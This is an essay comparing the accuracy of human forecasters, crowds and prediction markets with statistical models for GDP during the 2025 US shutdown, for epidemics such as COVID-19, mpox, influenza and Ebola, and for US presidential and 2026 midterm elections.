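Much of the US federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2025 (FY2026) Government Shutdown* (2026) collects forecasters' estimates of the effect on growth. The Congressional Budget Office, which does economic analysis for Congress, estimated that a six-week shutdown would take 1.5 percentage points off fourth-quarter growth. Goldman Sachs estimated 1.15 points, and the estimate in Federal Reserve officials' minutes from December was about one point.

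Even so, the forecasts from the models, markets and surveys that Economist Writing Every Day tracks were all well above 2%, and some were above 3%. The first estimate was 1.4%, later revised to 0.5%. The blog attributes the miss mainly to a fall in government spending that the models did not forecast.

A plausible reason is that the agencies count furloughed workers differently. In past shutdowns, BEA recorded the hours that federal employees didn't work as lost government output. But Congress granted the workers back pay, so the monthly survey of employers still counted them as employed. The furlough would not have shown up in a model that relied on those payroll figures. The shutdown also delayed many statistical releases and cancelled some, including October's unemployment rate.

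This cannot fully explain why people missed it too. They had a precedent, since BEA had estimated that lost hours in the shorter 2013 shutdown took 0.3 point off growth. But they disagreed about timing. The government reopened with about seven weeks of the quarter left, and the Congressional Research Service thought that the fall and rebound in spending might largely cancel out within it. Bloomberg's economists at first expected no visible effect if the shutdown ended within the quarter. Afterward they estimated a 1.3-point loss and forecast growth of 0.5%, which matches the revised figure, though with so many forecasters, one was likely to be close. Commerzbank, in an estimate made before the shutdown ended, kept its forecast at around 2%.

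The consensus missed the revised figure by more than 1.5 points, roughly the estimated effect of the shutdown. Many forecasters may have left the shutdown out or expected its effects to cancel out. They may also have allowed for it but been too optimistic about everything else. Either way, soft information helped little here, because forecasters could not tell from it which quarter would show the damage.

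### Why memorable quarters mislead

Each of these quarters is memorable because something unusual happened or someone's forecast was badly wrong. Cases chosen this way can show that a mechanism exists, such as economists reacting to a lockdown before it shows up in the data, but not how often that mechanism helps. They also tend to make forecasters who always expect something unusual look better than they are.

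Suppose growth is 3% in 19 quarters and −5% in the twentieth. One forecaster always predicts 3%, and a pessimist always predicts zero. In the slump, the pessimist misses by five points and the other forecaster by eight, so judging by the slump alone favors the pessimist. Over all 20 quarters, however, the pessimist's average miss is 3.1 points and the other forecaster's is 0.4. Foroni and colleagues acknowledge this danger in their own method, citing 2017 work by Lerch and colleagues that found that judging forecasts only on extreme events can favor models that do very badly on average. Similarly, the economists who wrongly expected a recession in 2023 would have looked perceptive if it had come.

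Including every quarter only partly solves the problem, because one crisis can dominate an RMSE. The New York Fed model's final forecast for spring 2020 missed by 19.2 points, which adds about as much to the sum of squared errors as 369 one-point misses. Higgins left out the first three quarters of 2020 when relating forecasters' disagreement to their errors. That is sensible for describing ordinary quarters, but it also removes the period when early judgment had its largest advantage over the models. Meehl's check on broken-leg claims would be fairer because it counts every override, including forgotten ones.

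## Epidemics: expert panels and crowds against disease models

A model has even less relevant data at the start of a new disease outbreak than in a sudden recession, because there is no earlier wave to learn from. If a short history gives judgment an early advantage, epidemic forecasts should show it. Epidemics also offer fairer evidence than memorable economic quarters do, because several research teams collected forecasts throughout an outbreak and scored all of them, including the bad ones.

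### The first weeks of COVID-19

The earliest of these panels started on 18 February 2020, before any large US modeling effort was public. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) describes 13 weekly surveys of researchers who model infectious diseases. McAndrew and Reich invited 72 experts, and 41 took part, about 19 in a typical week. The surveys contained 73 questions, 48 with measurable answers. For each question, McAndrew and Reich averaged the experts' probabilities with equal weights. The average ranked in the top half of the forecasts on 36 of 44 questions, though it was rarely the most accurate.

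Their benchmark was an imaginary "unskilled forecaster". Where the experts gave a smallest, most likely and largest value, this forecaster spread its probability evenly between the lowest and highest values any of them gave. The benchmark is odd because its range comes from the experts and it ignores the trend in the data. Even so, the median expert did worse than the benchmark at predicting the coming weekend's case count in the first five surveys, and better in seven of the last eight.

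The panel's central forecast of cases was on average 51% too low in the first four surveys. Over the other nine, the average error was 2.5%, although overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that figure. The experts were therefore least accurate when the data were scarcest. They improved after McAndrew and Reich began sending them weekly feedback on 9 March, but the task also became easier once cases stopped growing several-fold each week.

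The same experts did better on a question that seems harder, the number of US deaths by the end of 2020. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel put the chance of more than 100,000 deaths at 66% and of more than 250,000 at about 45%. The COVID Tracking Project eventually counted 336,802. The panel's central forecasts, from 150,000 to a little over 250,000, were all too low. All five of its ranges contained the outcome, but they were very wide, with one starting at 6,000 and another ending at 1.7 million.

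In late March, a model the federal government was using predicted 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August. The panel's death estimate was much closer. This covers only one outcome and one model, but it is about the only direct comparison from those weeks. The experts may have found deaths easier to predict than reported cases because case counts depended on how quickly testing expanded, while estimating deaths required only a rough idea of how many people would catch the disease and what share would die.

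Experts and models both underestimated the number of undetected infections. In seven surveys between 2 March and 27 April, the panel's median estimate of the share of infections that tests had confirmed was between 6% and 16%, and models published at the time gave similar estimates. But three of four models fitted in early 2021 put infections far higher, and some of the estimates implied that tests had confirmed as few as 0.1%. The early March estimates of total infections were too low by a factor of 100 to 1,000, though by late April they were closer.

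The experts' agreement with the models was probably not independent confirmation. The typical expert attributed 75% of their forecasts to models and experience and the rest to intuition, so the panel may have been repeating the models' mistake.

A panel can also answer questions for which nobody has built a model, but the answers can be hard to score. On 27 April the experts forecast Georgia's average daily cases in mid-May, giving 1,044 if the state kept loosening restrictions and 487 if it did not. The actual figure was about 600. Because Georgia extended its shelter-in-place order for people at high risk, McAndrew and Reich compared this figure with the second forecast and reported an error of 18%. But Georgia had already begun to reopen, and comparing the figure with the first forecast would give an error of 75%.

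### Experts, the public and overconfidence

Experts may still be worth consulting if they know more than other people. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, almost all between 7 and 12 April 2020. Everyone gave a best estimate of what four quantities would be at the end of the year, and a range for each that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer.

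| Quantity | Outcome | Experts' median | Public's median | Experts' ranges containing outcome | Public's ranges containing outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

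Experts and members of the public both underestimated the number of deaths and infections, and both were overconfident, but the experts did clearly better on both counts. Skill with numbers does not seem to explain their lead, since the ranges given by members of the public who scored in the top quarter of a numeracy test contained the outcome only 10–27% of the time.

Judged on deaths alone, the public would look better informed than it was, because people greatly underestimated how many people the virus would infect and greatly overestimated the share of them it would kill, and these errors partly canceled out. However, only the death count was measured directly. Recchia and colleagues calculated the number of infections by dividing deaths by a later estimate of the fatality rate, so the four results are not independent.

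The "experts" were also a broad group that included 65 statisticians and only 19 epidemiologists, all recruited through social media for an informal survey. Respondents gave a best estimate before a range, which tends to keep the range narrow and may have made everyone look more overconfident.

Modeling specialists made similar mistakes. Recchia and colleagues looked up the forecasts the American panel published after its survey of 16–17 March. The panel's 80% range for reported US cases by 22 March was 7,061 to 24,180, and the count was 33,404. For 29 March the range was 10,500 to 81,500, and the count was 139,061, more than the largest number 15 of the 18 experts had considered possible.

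McAndrew and Reich report that their panel's 90% ranges contained the case count in all 13 weeks. The two findings can be compatible, because a 90% range is wider than an 80% one and the forecast for 29 March was made two weeks ahead instead of one. Averaging also widens the range when experts disagree, so a panel's combined range can be wide enough even if most of its members' ranges are too narrow.

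Outbreak forecasts can also be too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of published forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic, in which only 37% came within 50–150% of the actual number of deaths. The epidemic was milder than the experts had predicted. Raising every expert estimate to correct for the low forecasts seen with COVID-19 would have made the Ebola forecasts worse.

### When there was no model to beat

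The early COVID-19 panels often provide the best forecasts available from those weeks because there are almost no others. Their scarcity made them useful, and McAndrew and Reich sent the panels' results to state and federal health agencies every week. But it doesn't show that judgment was more accurate than a model would have been, and neither does comparing the panels with an unskilled forecaster or with the public.

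The panel would have had to beat a simple rule chosen in advance, such as assuming that cases would grow by the same factor as in the previous week. Reported US cases quadrupled between 22 and 29 March, so such a rule might have beaten the panel in March and then overshot badly when growth slowed. Researchers can still test such a rule today, but they would be choosing it with knowledge of how the epidemic went.

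For *Assessing Human Judgment Forecasts in the Rapid Spread of the Mpox Outbreak*, McAndrew, Majumder and colleagues (2024) posted six questions on the forecasting platform Metaculus within two weeks of the first reported case in London in May 2022. By the end of July, 442 people had made 1,275 forecasts. For the five questions with numerical answers, such as the total cases in Canada by 1 July, the study compared the average of the crowd's forecasts with three simple models built afterward: a random walk, which predicts that the latest figure will persist, an autoregression, and a curve with a constant doubling time.

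The main measure was the weighted interval score, which most epidemic studies now use. It extends the absolute error to forecasts that come with ranges. For a single range from *l* to *u* that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the score is

$$(u - l) + \frac{2}{\alpha} \times (\text{distance by which the outcome falls outside the range})$$

Lower scores are better. An 80% range of 100 to 200 cases scores 100, its width, if the outcome is 150. If the outcome is 230, which is 30 cases above the range, it scores 100 + 10 × 30 = 400. The full score is a weighted average of the scores for several ranges and the error of the central forecast. It penalizes both vague and overconfident forecasts.

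The crowd beat all three models two to eight weeks ahead but lost to the random walk one week ahead. This is only weak evidence of the expected crossover, because all five counts were cumulative and could only rise. A random walk was bound to be too low two months ahead, and a crowd could beat it just by expecting some growth. McAndrew and colleagues chose the models to imitate simple ways people might forecast, and say the models are not rigorous attempts to predict mpox. The test did favor the models in one respect, since they were not run on figures that were later revised.

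Old forecasts may explain the crowd's loss at one week, as they did for some of the GDP surveys. Participants typically made their last forecast about a week after their first, while the random walk always had the latest count. The crowd's ranges also barely narrowed as the deadline approached. A week before the Canadian question closed, the crowd still put a 10% chance on a total of 38 cases or fewer, although Canada already had 260.

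Part of the crowd's success may have come from the logarithmic scale on which Metaculus collected some forecasts. Most individuals underestimated the outbreak, but this scale turns a curve that looks symmetrical into one with a long upper tail. That tail put some probability on the large numbers that occurred, perhaps without the forecasters intending it. On the sixth question, whether the World Health Organization would declare an international emergency, the crowd's median stayed at 39–40% for the three weeks before the declaration. A 40% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

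### A familiar disease and an unfamiliar one

Influenza returns every winter, so forecasters have many past seasons to learn from. *A human judgment approach to epidemiological forecasting* (Farrow, Brooks and colleagues, 2017) describes Epicast, a website that showed volunteers the current flu season's curve so far, along with past seasons, and let them draw the rest by hand. The curve showed the percentage of patients visiting a doctor who had flu-like symptoms. Epicast used the median of the drawings as its prediction. An average of 16 people took part each week in the 2014–15 season and 12 in 2015–16.

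Epicast's forecasts for one to four weeks ahead were closer to the truth than those of each of four statistical systems more than half the time. Two of those systems shared first place with Epicast in the US government's 2015–16 forecasting contest. However, the statistical systems almost always had better log scores for the timing and height of the season's peak. People therefore did best at short horizons, where they had recent data to build on.

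The poor log scores may partly reflect how Epicast calculated its probabilities. It measured uncertainty by how much the volunteers disagreed. If every volunteer thought there was a 60% chance that flu activity would stay the same the next week, they would all draw a flat line, and Epicast would treat that outcome as nearly certain.

The volunteers also had to deal with revisions. In one region, the first figure for a week in January 2015 was 6.2%. It was revised to 5.6% a week later and eventually settled at 5.0%. Anyone who drew a forecast from the first figure started more than a percentage point too high.

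Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease, was new to most of the Americas when it spread there in 2014. Farrow and colleagues asked 12 experts to draw case curves for 55 countries and territories. One week ahead, fewer than a third of the predictions were within 10% of the actual count, compared with almost half for flu. Ten weeks ahead, more than half were off by over 50%. Their system, Epicast, ranked in the top quarter of a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency but was not among the six winners.

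Farrow and colleagues conclude that their method works best when an event recurs regularly, many past examples exist and new data arrive quickly. This is close to the opposite of the early-judgment hypothesis, though it fits Kahneman and Klein's view that intuition needs practice in a regular environment. The comparison between the two diseases is imperfect because chikungunya counts were cumulative and came out irregularly, which would make them harder for any method to predict. Still, the result suggests that people also need past data, and that a shortage of it does not automatically favor them over a model.

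### Why deaths suit models better than cases

By autumn 2020 forecasters had months of COVID-19 data and plenty of models. In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (2022), Bosse, Abbott and colleagues compared a small crowd's forecasts with those of several models every week from 12 October 2020 to 1 March 2021. All the forecasts went to a forecast hub, which collects predictions from many research teams in the same format. The main benchmark was the hub ensemble, the median of the other teams' models, with about five models in an average week.

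The researchers also ran two models of their own, with as little manual intervention as possible. The renewal model calculates new infections as

$$I_t = R_t \sum_s w_s I_{t-s}$$

Here *I* is the number of infections on each day, the weights *w* describe how infectious people are *s* days after they catch the virus, and *R* is the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. The model held *R* constant after the forecast date, which amounts to continuing the latest exponential trend. The convolution model, which forecast only deaths, used reported cases:

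$$D_t = \rho \sum_s f_s C_{t-s}$$

In this equation, *D* is deaths, *C* is reported cases, ρ is the share of cases that end in death, and *f* is the distribution of delays from case report to death. The table shows weighted interval scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the hub ensemble's score.

| Forecast | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Crowd | 0.89 | 1.26 |
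| Renewal model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Convolution model | – | 1.22 |

The crowd's score was 11% better than the ensemble's for cases and 26% worse for deaths. The pattern was the same at every horizon from one to four weeks. A simple example shows why deaths suit models. Suppose that 2% of cases end in death, half of them two weeks after the report and half three weeks after. If there were 20,000 cases last week and 30,000 this week, then deaths in two weeks' time will be

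$$0.02 \times (0.5 \times 30{,}000 + 0.5 \times 20{,}000) = 500$$

Everyone who will be in that figure is already in the case data, so the forecast is mostly arithmetic, and people are poor at adding up delays in their heads. For deaths three weeks ahead, half the sum depends on next week's cases, which are still unknown. At four weeks, all of it depends on future cases. Consistent with this, the convolution model lost its advantage over the crowd at those two horizons.

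Cases have no equally good early signal, and they can change direction when a government acts or people change their behavior. No method predicted the November peak in Germany, and all of them badly overshot it. The crowd adapted fastest afterward and the hub ensemble slowest. The crowd's forecasters may have known about the partial lockdown of 2 November and the stricter testing rules of 11 November, and this soft information seems to have helped them recognize the turn only after it had happened.

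The crowd's lead on cases came largely from avoiding very large errors, which dominate average scores. But the crowd was badly overconfident. Its 90% ranges contained only 55% of outcomes two weeks ahead and 38% four weeks ahead. It was also small, with a median of six people per forecast, and the only two who took part every week also wrote the study. Because the crowd's forecast was an average, its lead over the single renewal model is not surprising. Averaging is a weaker explanation for its lead over the ensemble, which also combined forecasts.

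### The British replication

The same team repeated the test in Britain from May to August 2021 with a public tournament, described in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024). Ninety people took part, a median of 17 a week, although most submitted only one forecast. They could forecast cases and deaths directly, or forecast *R* and let a computer calculate cases and deaths from it. The table again shows scores two weeks ahead relative to a hub ensemble, first on the ordinary scale and then on a log scale.

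| Crowd forecast | Cases | Cases, log scale | Deaths | Deaths, log scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct forecasts | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| Forecasts through *R* | 1.20 | 0.93 | 2.10 | 1.98 |
| Both together | 1.05 | 0.91 | 1.06 | 0.97 |

Whether the whole crowd beat the ensemble depended on the scale used to measure error. If the true number is 100,000, forecasts of 50,000 and 150,000 miss by the same amount on the ordinary scale. On the log scale, the first misses by 0.69 and the second by 0.41, because the first is off by a factor of 2 and the second by a factor of 1.5. The ensemble tended to forecast fewer cases than the crowd. This helped it on the ordinary scale, where the weeks just after the July peak dominated the average, and hurt it on the log scale, where underestimating the earlier rise counted for more.

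The better scale depends on the purpose. A hospital manager deciding how many beds to prepare might prefer the ordinary scale, while someone judging whether a forecaster understood the growth rate might prefer the logarithmic one. At the longer horizon of four weeks, the hub ensemble predicted cases better than human judgment did on both scales.

On the ordinary scale, direct human forecasts were slightly worse than the ensemble on cases and better on deaths, so the German and Polish pattern did not reappear. Because they had only 13 weeks of forecasts, Bosse and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence against the earlier result, and they cite a study by McAndrew and others in which people, as in the earlier result, did relatively worse on deaths. A plausible reason for the difference is that vaccination had loosened the connection between cases and deaths, and deaths kept rising slowly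 after cases peaked. A model is good at forecasting deaths from cases only while the share of cases that end in death is stable or the model can keep up with changes in it.

The death forecasts made through *R* fit this explanation. The computer converted predicted cases into deaths using a fixed ratio, and participants could neither adjust the ratio nor see the death forecast that their choice of *R* implied. The resulting forecasts were about twice as bad as the ensemble's. It is hard to tell how much of this gap came from changes in the actual ratio and how much from the clumsy interface.

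### Ebola specialists near the end of an outbreak

Field experts may have local knowledge that models and online crowds lack. Munday, Rosello and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, interviewed 15 Ebola specialists about the outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between November 2019 and March 2020. Each month the specialists gave probabilities that the number of cases in a health zone would reach 2, 6, 10 or 20. About half the interviews were with people who were in the outbreak area or had been there in the previous two weeks.

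The researchers compared them with two models of how the disease spreads between zones. In the gravity model, the connection between two zones is proportional to the product of their populations divided by a power of the distance between them. The other model allowed spread only between neighboring zones. Both models used cases from the previous 60 days.

Overall, the average of the experts' forecasts had a Brier score similar to the models'. The gravity model was the most accurate individual forecast at the two-case threshold, where 12 of the 15 experts expected too many zones to have cases. For example, the experts gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance of at least two cases in December, and it had none. They also underestimated the chance of large flare-ups, giving Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases in January, when it had 22.

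The experts did better in March, when the study area had no cases. They broadly expected this, while both models still predicted too much spread. The experts also had a better average score than the models in zones outside the main survey, which each expert could nominate as being at risk. This is weaker evidence of local knowledge than it seems, because the researchers counted every zone an expert did not mention as a forecast of zero, which was almost always right. Only two such zones, Butembo and Katwa, had at least two cases in any month, and just two of ten experts gave them a substantial chance of doing so.

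Munday and colleagues interviewed some experts up to two weeks before the month began, while the models used data up to its first day, which probably put the experts at a slight disadvantage. The study started in the closing phase of the epidemic, so it provides little evidence about the first weeks of an outbreak, when experts would have had less experience of the local situation and the models would have had fewer cases to fit.

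### Predicting flu from one number

A very simple rule can be hard to beat in short-term forecasting. Google Flu Trends estimated current flu activity in the US from web searches. Its first version used 45 search variables chosen from 50 million queries. It failed to predict the swine flu outbreak of 2009, and Google's engineers responded by using about 160 variables. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, and Google shut the system down in 2015.

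Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, tested a rule that predicts this week's share of doctor visits related to flu will be the same as in the latest official report. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule's mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

Those figures use the final data. On the data as first published, the rule's error was 0.27 and Google's was 0.42. Some of the increase is probably because the first published data are missing for several summers, when there is little flu and errors are small. A regression on the same single number had an error of 0.24, so the rule was not the best simple method on the data that forecasters had, but both were much better than Google's system.

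The rule mechanically repeats the latest value. Katsikopoulos and colleagues based it on research into how people rely on recent experience when things change quickly, but no person made any of these forecasts, so it is a good test of whether people add anything beyond simplicity. The random walk in the mpox study makes the same central forecast, and it beat a crowd of Metaculus forecasters at predicting one week ahead. Epicast's volunteers beat sophisticated statistical systems at predicting one week ahead, but they weren't compared with a forecast that repeats the latest value.

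The rule worked partly because it could not learn the wrong lesson. Google's system had learned from years in which flu peaked in winter, so it missed an outbreak that began out of season. The rule had no seasons to unlearn and was never more than a week behind. In their *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues add a version that allows for growth:

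$$p_t = o_{t-1} + a\,(o_{t-1} - o_{t-2})$$

Here *p* is the forecast, *o* is the observed figure, and *a* is the share of the latest change that the forecaster expects to continue. Setting *a* to 0 gives the original rule, and 1 continues the trend in full. For flu, continuing all or part of the trend reduced the mean absolute error only slightly. It should matter more in a new epidemic, when cases can quadruple in a week and repeating the last figure would give a forecast that is far too low.

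They also cite an Austrian analysis in which a simple rule based on the steepest recent trend forecast COVID-19 cases better than the experts advising the government. Those experts relied on a combination of complex epidemic models, so the result is stronger evidence against such models than against human judgment.

The econometric case for such rules is strongest just after an unnoticed structural break. Castle showed that if the average level of a series suddenly shifts, repeating the last value gives a forecast for the next period with no expected bias, while the model that was best before the shift gives a biased one. But in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, Castle warns against confusing simplicity with adaptability. A larger model that quickly adjusts to the new level could do just as well, and could also use information not contained in the last value.

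## Elections: experts, polls and economic models months before the vote

Forecasters have a little more to learn from with elections than with a new disease. The United States has elected a president only 20 times since the Second World War, but economic figures come out throughout a president's term, well before most of the polls. Researchers have also kept dated expert forecasts from as early as ten months before the vote, so the record of long-range expert judgment is better for elections than for epidemics.

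### Why early polls predict poorly

A poll asks people how they would vote today. Anyone who uses it as a forecast assumes that few of them will change their minds and that the undecided will split like everyone else. Vaughan Williams and Reade (2016), in *Forecasting elections*, summarize work by Gelman and King, who found that polls swing widely during a presidential campaign even though the result is fairly predictable from the start. This is partly because voters learn as the campaign goes on, so their early answers to pollsters are a poor guide to how they eventually vote.

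Some of the errors have a predictable direction. *Combining forecasts for elections* (Rothschild, 2015) cites evidence that early leads tend to shrink and that polls understate support for incumbents. Party conventions also move the polls, partly by changing which side's supporters are willing to answer a pollster. A statistician can correct for such patterns. For example, if half of a typical lead disappears by the election, a ten-point lead becomes a forecast of five. An expert who beats the raw polls months ahead may only be making the same kind of correction.

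### Forecasting the vote from the economy

A fundamentals model ignores polls about the candidates. It predicts the vote from conditions such as economic growth, on the theory that voters reward or punish the party in power for its record. One of the simplest is the "time for change" model of the political scientist Alan Abramowitz. One version of it is

$$V = 47.3 + 0.107A + 0.541G + 4.4F$$

Here *V* is the incumbent party's percentage of the two-party vote (votes for the Democrat or the Republican). *A* is the president's net approval in the middle of the election year (the percentage who approve minus the percentage who disapprove), and *G* is annualized GDP growth in the second quarter. *F* is 1 if the president is running after the party's first term in office, and 0 otherwise.

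In mid-2016, Barack Obama's net approval was about 6, and BEA's first estimate of second-quarter growth was 1.2%. Obama was not running, so *F* was 0, and the forecast for Hillary Clinton was

$$47.3 + 0.107 \times 6 + 0.541 \times 1.2 \approx 48.6$$

Graefe (2018), in *Predicting elections*, lists the same figure as Abramowitz's forecast of 29 July 2016. Clinton won 51.1% of the two-party vote, so the model missed by 2.5 points. (Donald Trump still won the presidency, because the Electoral College decides the winner state by state.)

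The model has four coefficients, and there had been only 17 postwar elections to estimate them on. With so few cases, modelers can choose different variables and still fit the past well. In late October 2016, the forecasts for Clinton from the five fundamentals models that Graefe tracked ranged from 44.0% to 53.9% and averaged 48.4%. More economic data did not always make forecasts more accurate. The economist Ray Fair first forecast 48.7% for the Democrats in 2016, two years ahead, and by October 2016 his forecast had fallen to 44.0%. In three of the four elections from 2004 to 2016, Fair's last forecast was further from the result than his first.

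### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

Graefe mainly examines whether experts can tell which way the polls are wrong. The PollyVote research project had asked a changing panel of experts, mostly American political scientists, to predict the national vote in the four presidential elections from 2004 to 2016. Graefe compared 452 of their forecasts with a simple average of polls from the same day.

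Excluding two forecasts that were practically identical to the polls, 277 of 450 expert forecasts (62%) differed from the polls in the direction of the eventual result. Yet the typical expert's forecast missed by 1.6 percentage points and the polling average by 1.5, a difference of 7% before rounding. This is partly because 81 of the 277 forecasts went too far in the right direction and ended up further from the result than the polls were. The other 173 forecasts went in the wrong direction, so 56% of all 452 forecasts were less accurate than the polls.

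Most experts can adjust a poll-based forecast in the right direction while their average error is still larger than the polls'. Suppose the polls give a candidate 50% and the result is 51%, an error of one point. Three of five experts move the right way, to 50.5%, 51.5% and 53%, and two move the wrong way, to 49.5% and 49%. The experts' average error is 1.3 points.

Graefe's test puts experts at a greater disadvantage than most of the GDP comparisons did, because it compares individual experts with an average of many polls. The panel's average would probably have done better than its typical member. Experts were more accurate than the polls in 2008, less accurate in 2004 and about equally accurate in 2012 and 2016. They erred in the same direction as the polls in all four elections, which suggests that the experts relied heavily on the polls. The 62% may not hold elsewhere. In a similar German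 study of 4,494 forecasts for three federal elections, experts misjudged the direction of the polls' error more than half the time.

Graefe then averaged each expert's forecast with the polls and with the five fundamentals models.

| Forecast | Average miss, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fundamentals models | 3.2 |
| Typical expert | 1.6 |
| Polling average | 1.5 |
| Expert and polls | 1.4 |
| Expert, polls and fundamentals | 1.2 |

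Adding the fundamentals models, the least accurate of the three methods, to the expert and poll forecasts produced the most accurate average, with an error 24% below the typical expert's and 19% below the polls'. The models helped because they erred differently from the experts and polls. In 2016, the polls overestimated the Democratic vote by an average of 1.5 points and the experts by 1.7, while the late-October average of the models was 2.7 points too low, so the combined forecast was off by less than 0.2 points. Combining the three also worked in 2004, but in 2008 and 2012 all three erred in the same direction, and the combination did not beat both the experts and the polls. Graefe thinks the experts gave too little weight to their colleagues' models.

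### Accuracy at long horizons

Graefe pooled forecasts made from more than ten months before the vote to the day before it, so the 7% does not show whether experts did better early on. Vaughan Williams and Reade broke down accuracy by weeks left before the vote, using PollyVote's experts for 2004, 2008 and 2012. They counted how often each kind of forecast picked the popular-vote winner.

| Method | Picked the winner |
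|---|---|
| PollyVote experts | 93% |
| Betfair (betting exchange) | 86% |
| Intrade (prediction market) | 84% |
| Polls | 71% |
| Economic equation based on Fair's | 57% |

The methods were tested on different elections. The polls covered 394 contests, including primaries, and were right 77% of the time in presidential races. The economic equation produced only 14 forecasts, made one week before the vote, and eight were correct.

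Between 38 and 21 weeks before the election, the experts were right every time, and they were slightly less accurate closer to the vote. Polls of all kinds were right only about 60% of the time 13 weeks out and about 80% two weeks out. The experts' perfect record is weaker evidence for early judgment than it looks, because it must come from only two elections, 2008 and 2012, with many experts repeatedly making the same two correct calls. PollyVote's first survey for 2004 was only 17 weeks before that election. Early presidential polls also did well, with slightly over 90% having the right candidate ahead between 23 and 19 weeks out.

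### Asking citizens who will win

Some pollsters ask people who they think will win as well as who they want to win. PollyVote's *Citizen forecasts* describes a study of the last 100 days before each of the seven presidential elections from 1988 to 2012. Forecasts based on who people thought would win had errors 51% smaller than the polls' and 6% smaller than the prediction markets'. People may be drawing on what they know about how their friends and relatives plan to vote, so each answer may contain information about several voters.

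The answers need an equation to turn them into a vote share. PollyVote's current one is

$$V = 41.4 + 15.9E$$

where *E* is the share of respondents, among those who name a major-party candidate, who expect the incumbent party to win. A citizen forecast is therefore partly a model. The equation corrects people's answers using past elections, and polls also improve when a forecaster corrects them in this way, so the 51% may exaggerate how much better people's expectations are.

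The equation can forecast a popular-vote loss for the incumbent party's candidate even when most respondents expect that candidate to win, and this may have happened in 2024. For the equation to forecast 50% for Kamala Harris, the share of respondents expecting her to win had to be *E* = (50 − 41.4)/15.9, or about 54%. An even split would have given her 49.4%. A month before the vote, citizen forecasts gave Trump a slight advantage in the popular vote, so fewer than 54% of respondents expected Harris to win, but possibly still a majority.

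Polling averages at that point had Harris ahead by about three points. An average of all the methods gave her 50.8% of the two-party vote, and experts and bettors were no more pessimistic about her than that. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points. The citizen forecasts were right, and so were several models that left out polls about the candidates and tended to be more favorable to Trump. Longer-range forecasts for 2024 are hard to use because Harris replaced Joe Biden only in late July, so earlier forecasts were about a different candidate.

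### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay, for example, $1 if a candidate wins, so a price of 60 cents implies a chance of about 60%. Months before the vote, prices can be misleading for reasons unrelated to anyone's judgment. Rothschild gives the example of an investor who is 95% sure of a result 100 days ahead. If tying up the money costs 2 cents and trading costs 3 cents, the investor will pay at most 90 cents. Other investors' preference for longshots may lower the price further, to 85 cents or less. Converting prices into probabilities therefore requires another statistical correction.

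Rothschild corrected polls, markets and a fundamentals model separately, using 202 state-level presidential and Senate races from 2004 to 2010. At 130 days before the vote, the best forecast was an average of all three. The fundamentals model added less as the election approached, and nothing by Election Day. This is nearly the opposite of the pattern in spring 2020, when people did better than the models while data were scarce. In elections, a formula based on past results is most useful early, because there is little other evidence and the economic data it needs are already available.

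### The 2026 midterms

In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress by larger margins than most forecasters expected. They won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, according to Scripps News' *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026), and at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats, up from 47.

Professional analysts rate each race on a scale from safe for one party, through "leans", to toss-up. They use polls and soft information such as party spending and private conversations with campaigns. Sabato's Crystal Ball, one of the best-known groups, wrote at the start of the election cycle that a net gain of two Senate seats would be a good result for Democrats (Political Wire, *Democrats Favored to Capture House and Senate*, 2026), but they gained at least seven.

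Six weeks before the vote, Sabato's Crystal Ball rated 211 House seats as at least leaning Democratic, 203 as at least leaning Republican and 21 as toss-ups (Kondik, 2026, *Rating Changes Toward Democrats Across the Board*). The Democratic-leaning seats and toss-ups together came to 232, so Democrats must have won at least 26 seats that were rated as at least leaning Republican. In the Senate, the same two groups came to 53 seats, one fewer than Democrats won. Two weeks before the vote, the Crystal Ball changed 28 House ratings, which put Democrats past the 218 seats needed for a majority (Zimmermann, 2026, *Sabato's Crystal Ball changes 28 House race ratings*). The final ratings were still too cautious, and Kondik wrote afterward in *Notes on the State of a Wipeout* that "we should have gone bigger".

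A statistical model did better over the same months. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) compares the FiftyPlusOne model with two prediction markets. The table shows the probability each gave to a Democratic majority.

| Forecast | House, average from late May | House, eve of election | Senate, average from late May | Senate, eve of election |
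|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne | 89% | 98% | 57% | 79% |
| Polymarket | 87% | 94.5% | 52% | 76% |
| Kalshi | 84% | 94% | 51% | 75.5% |

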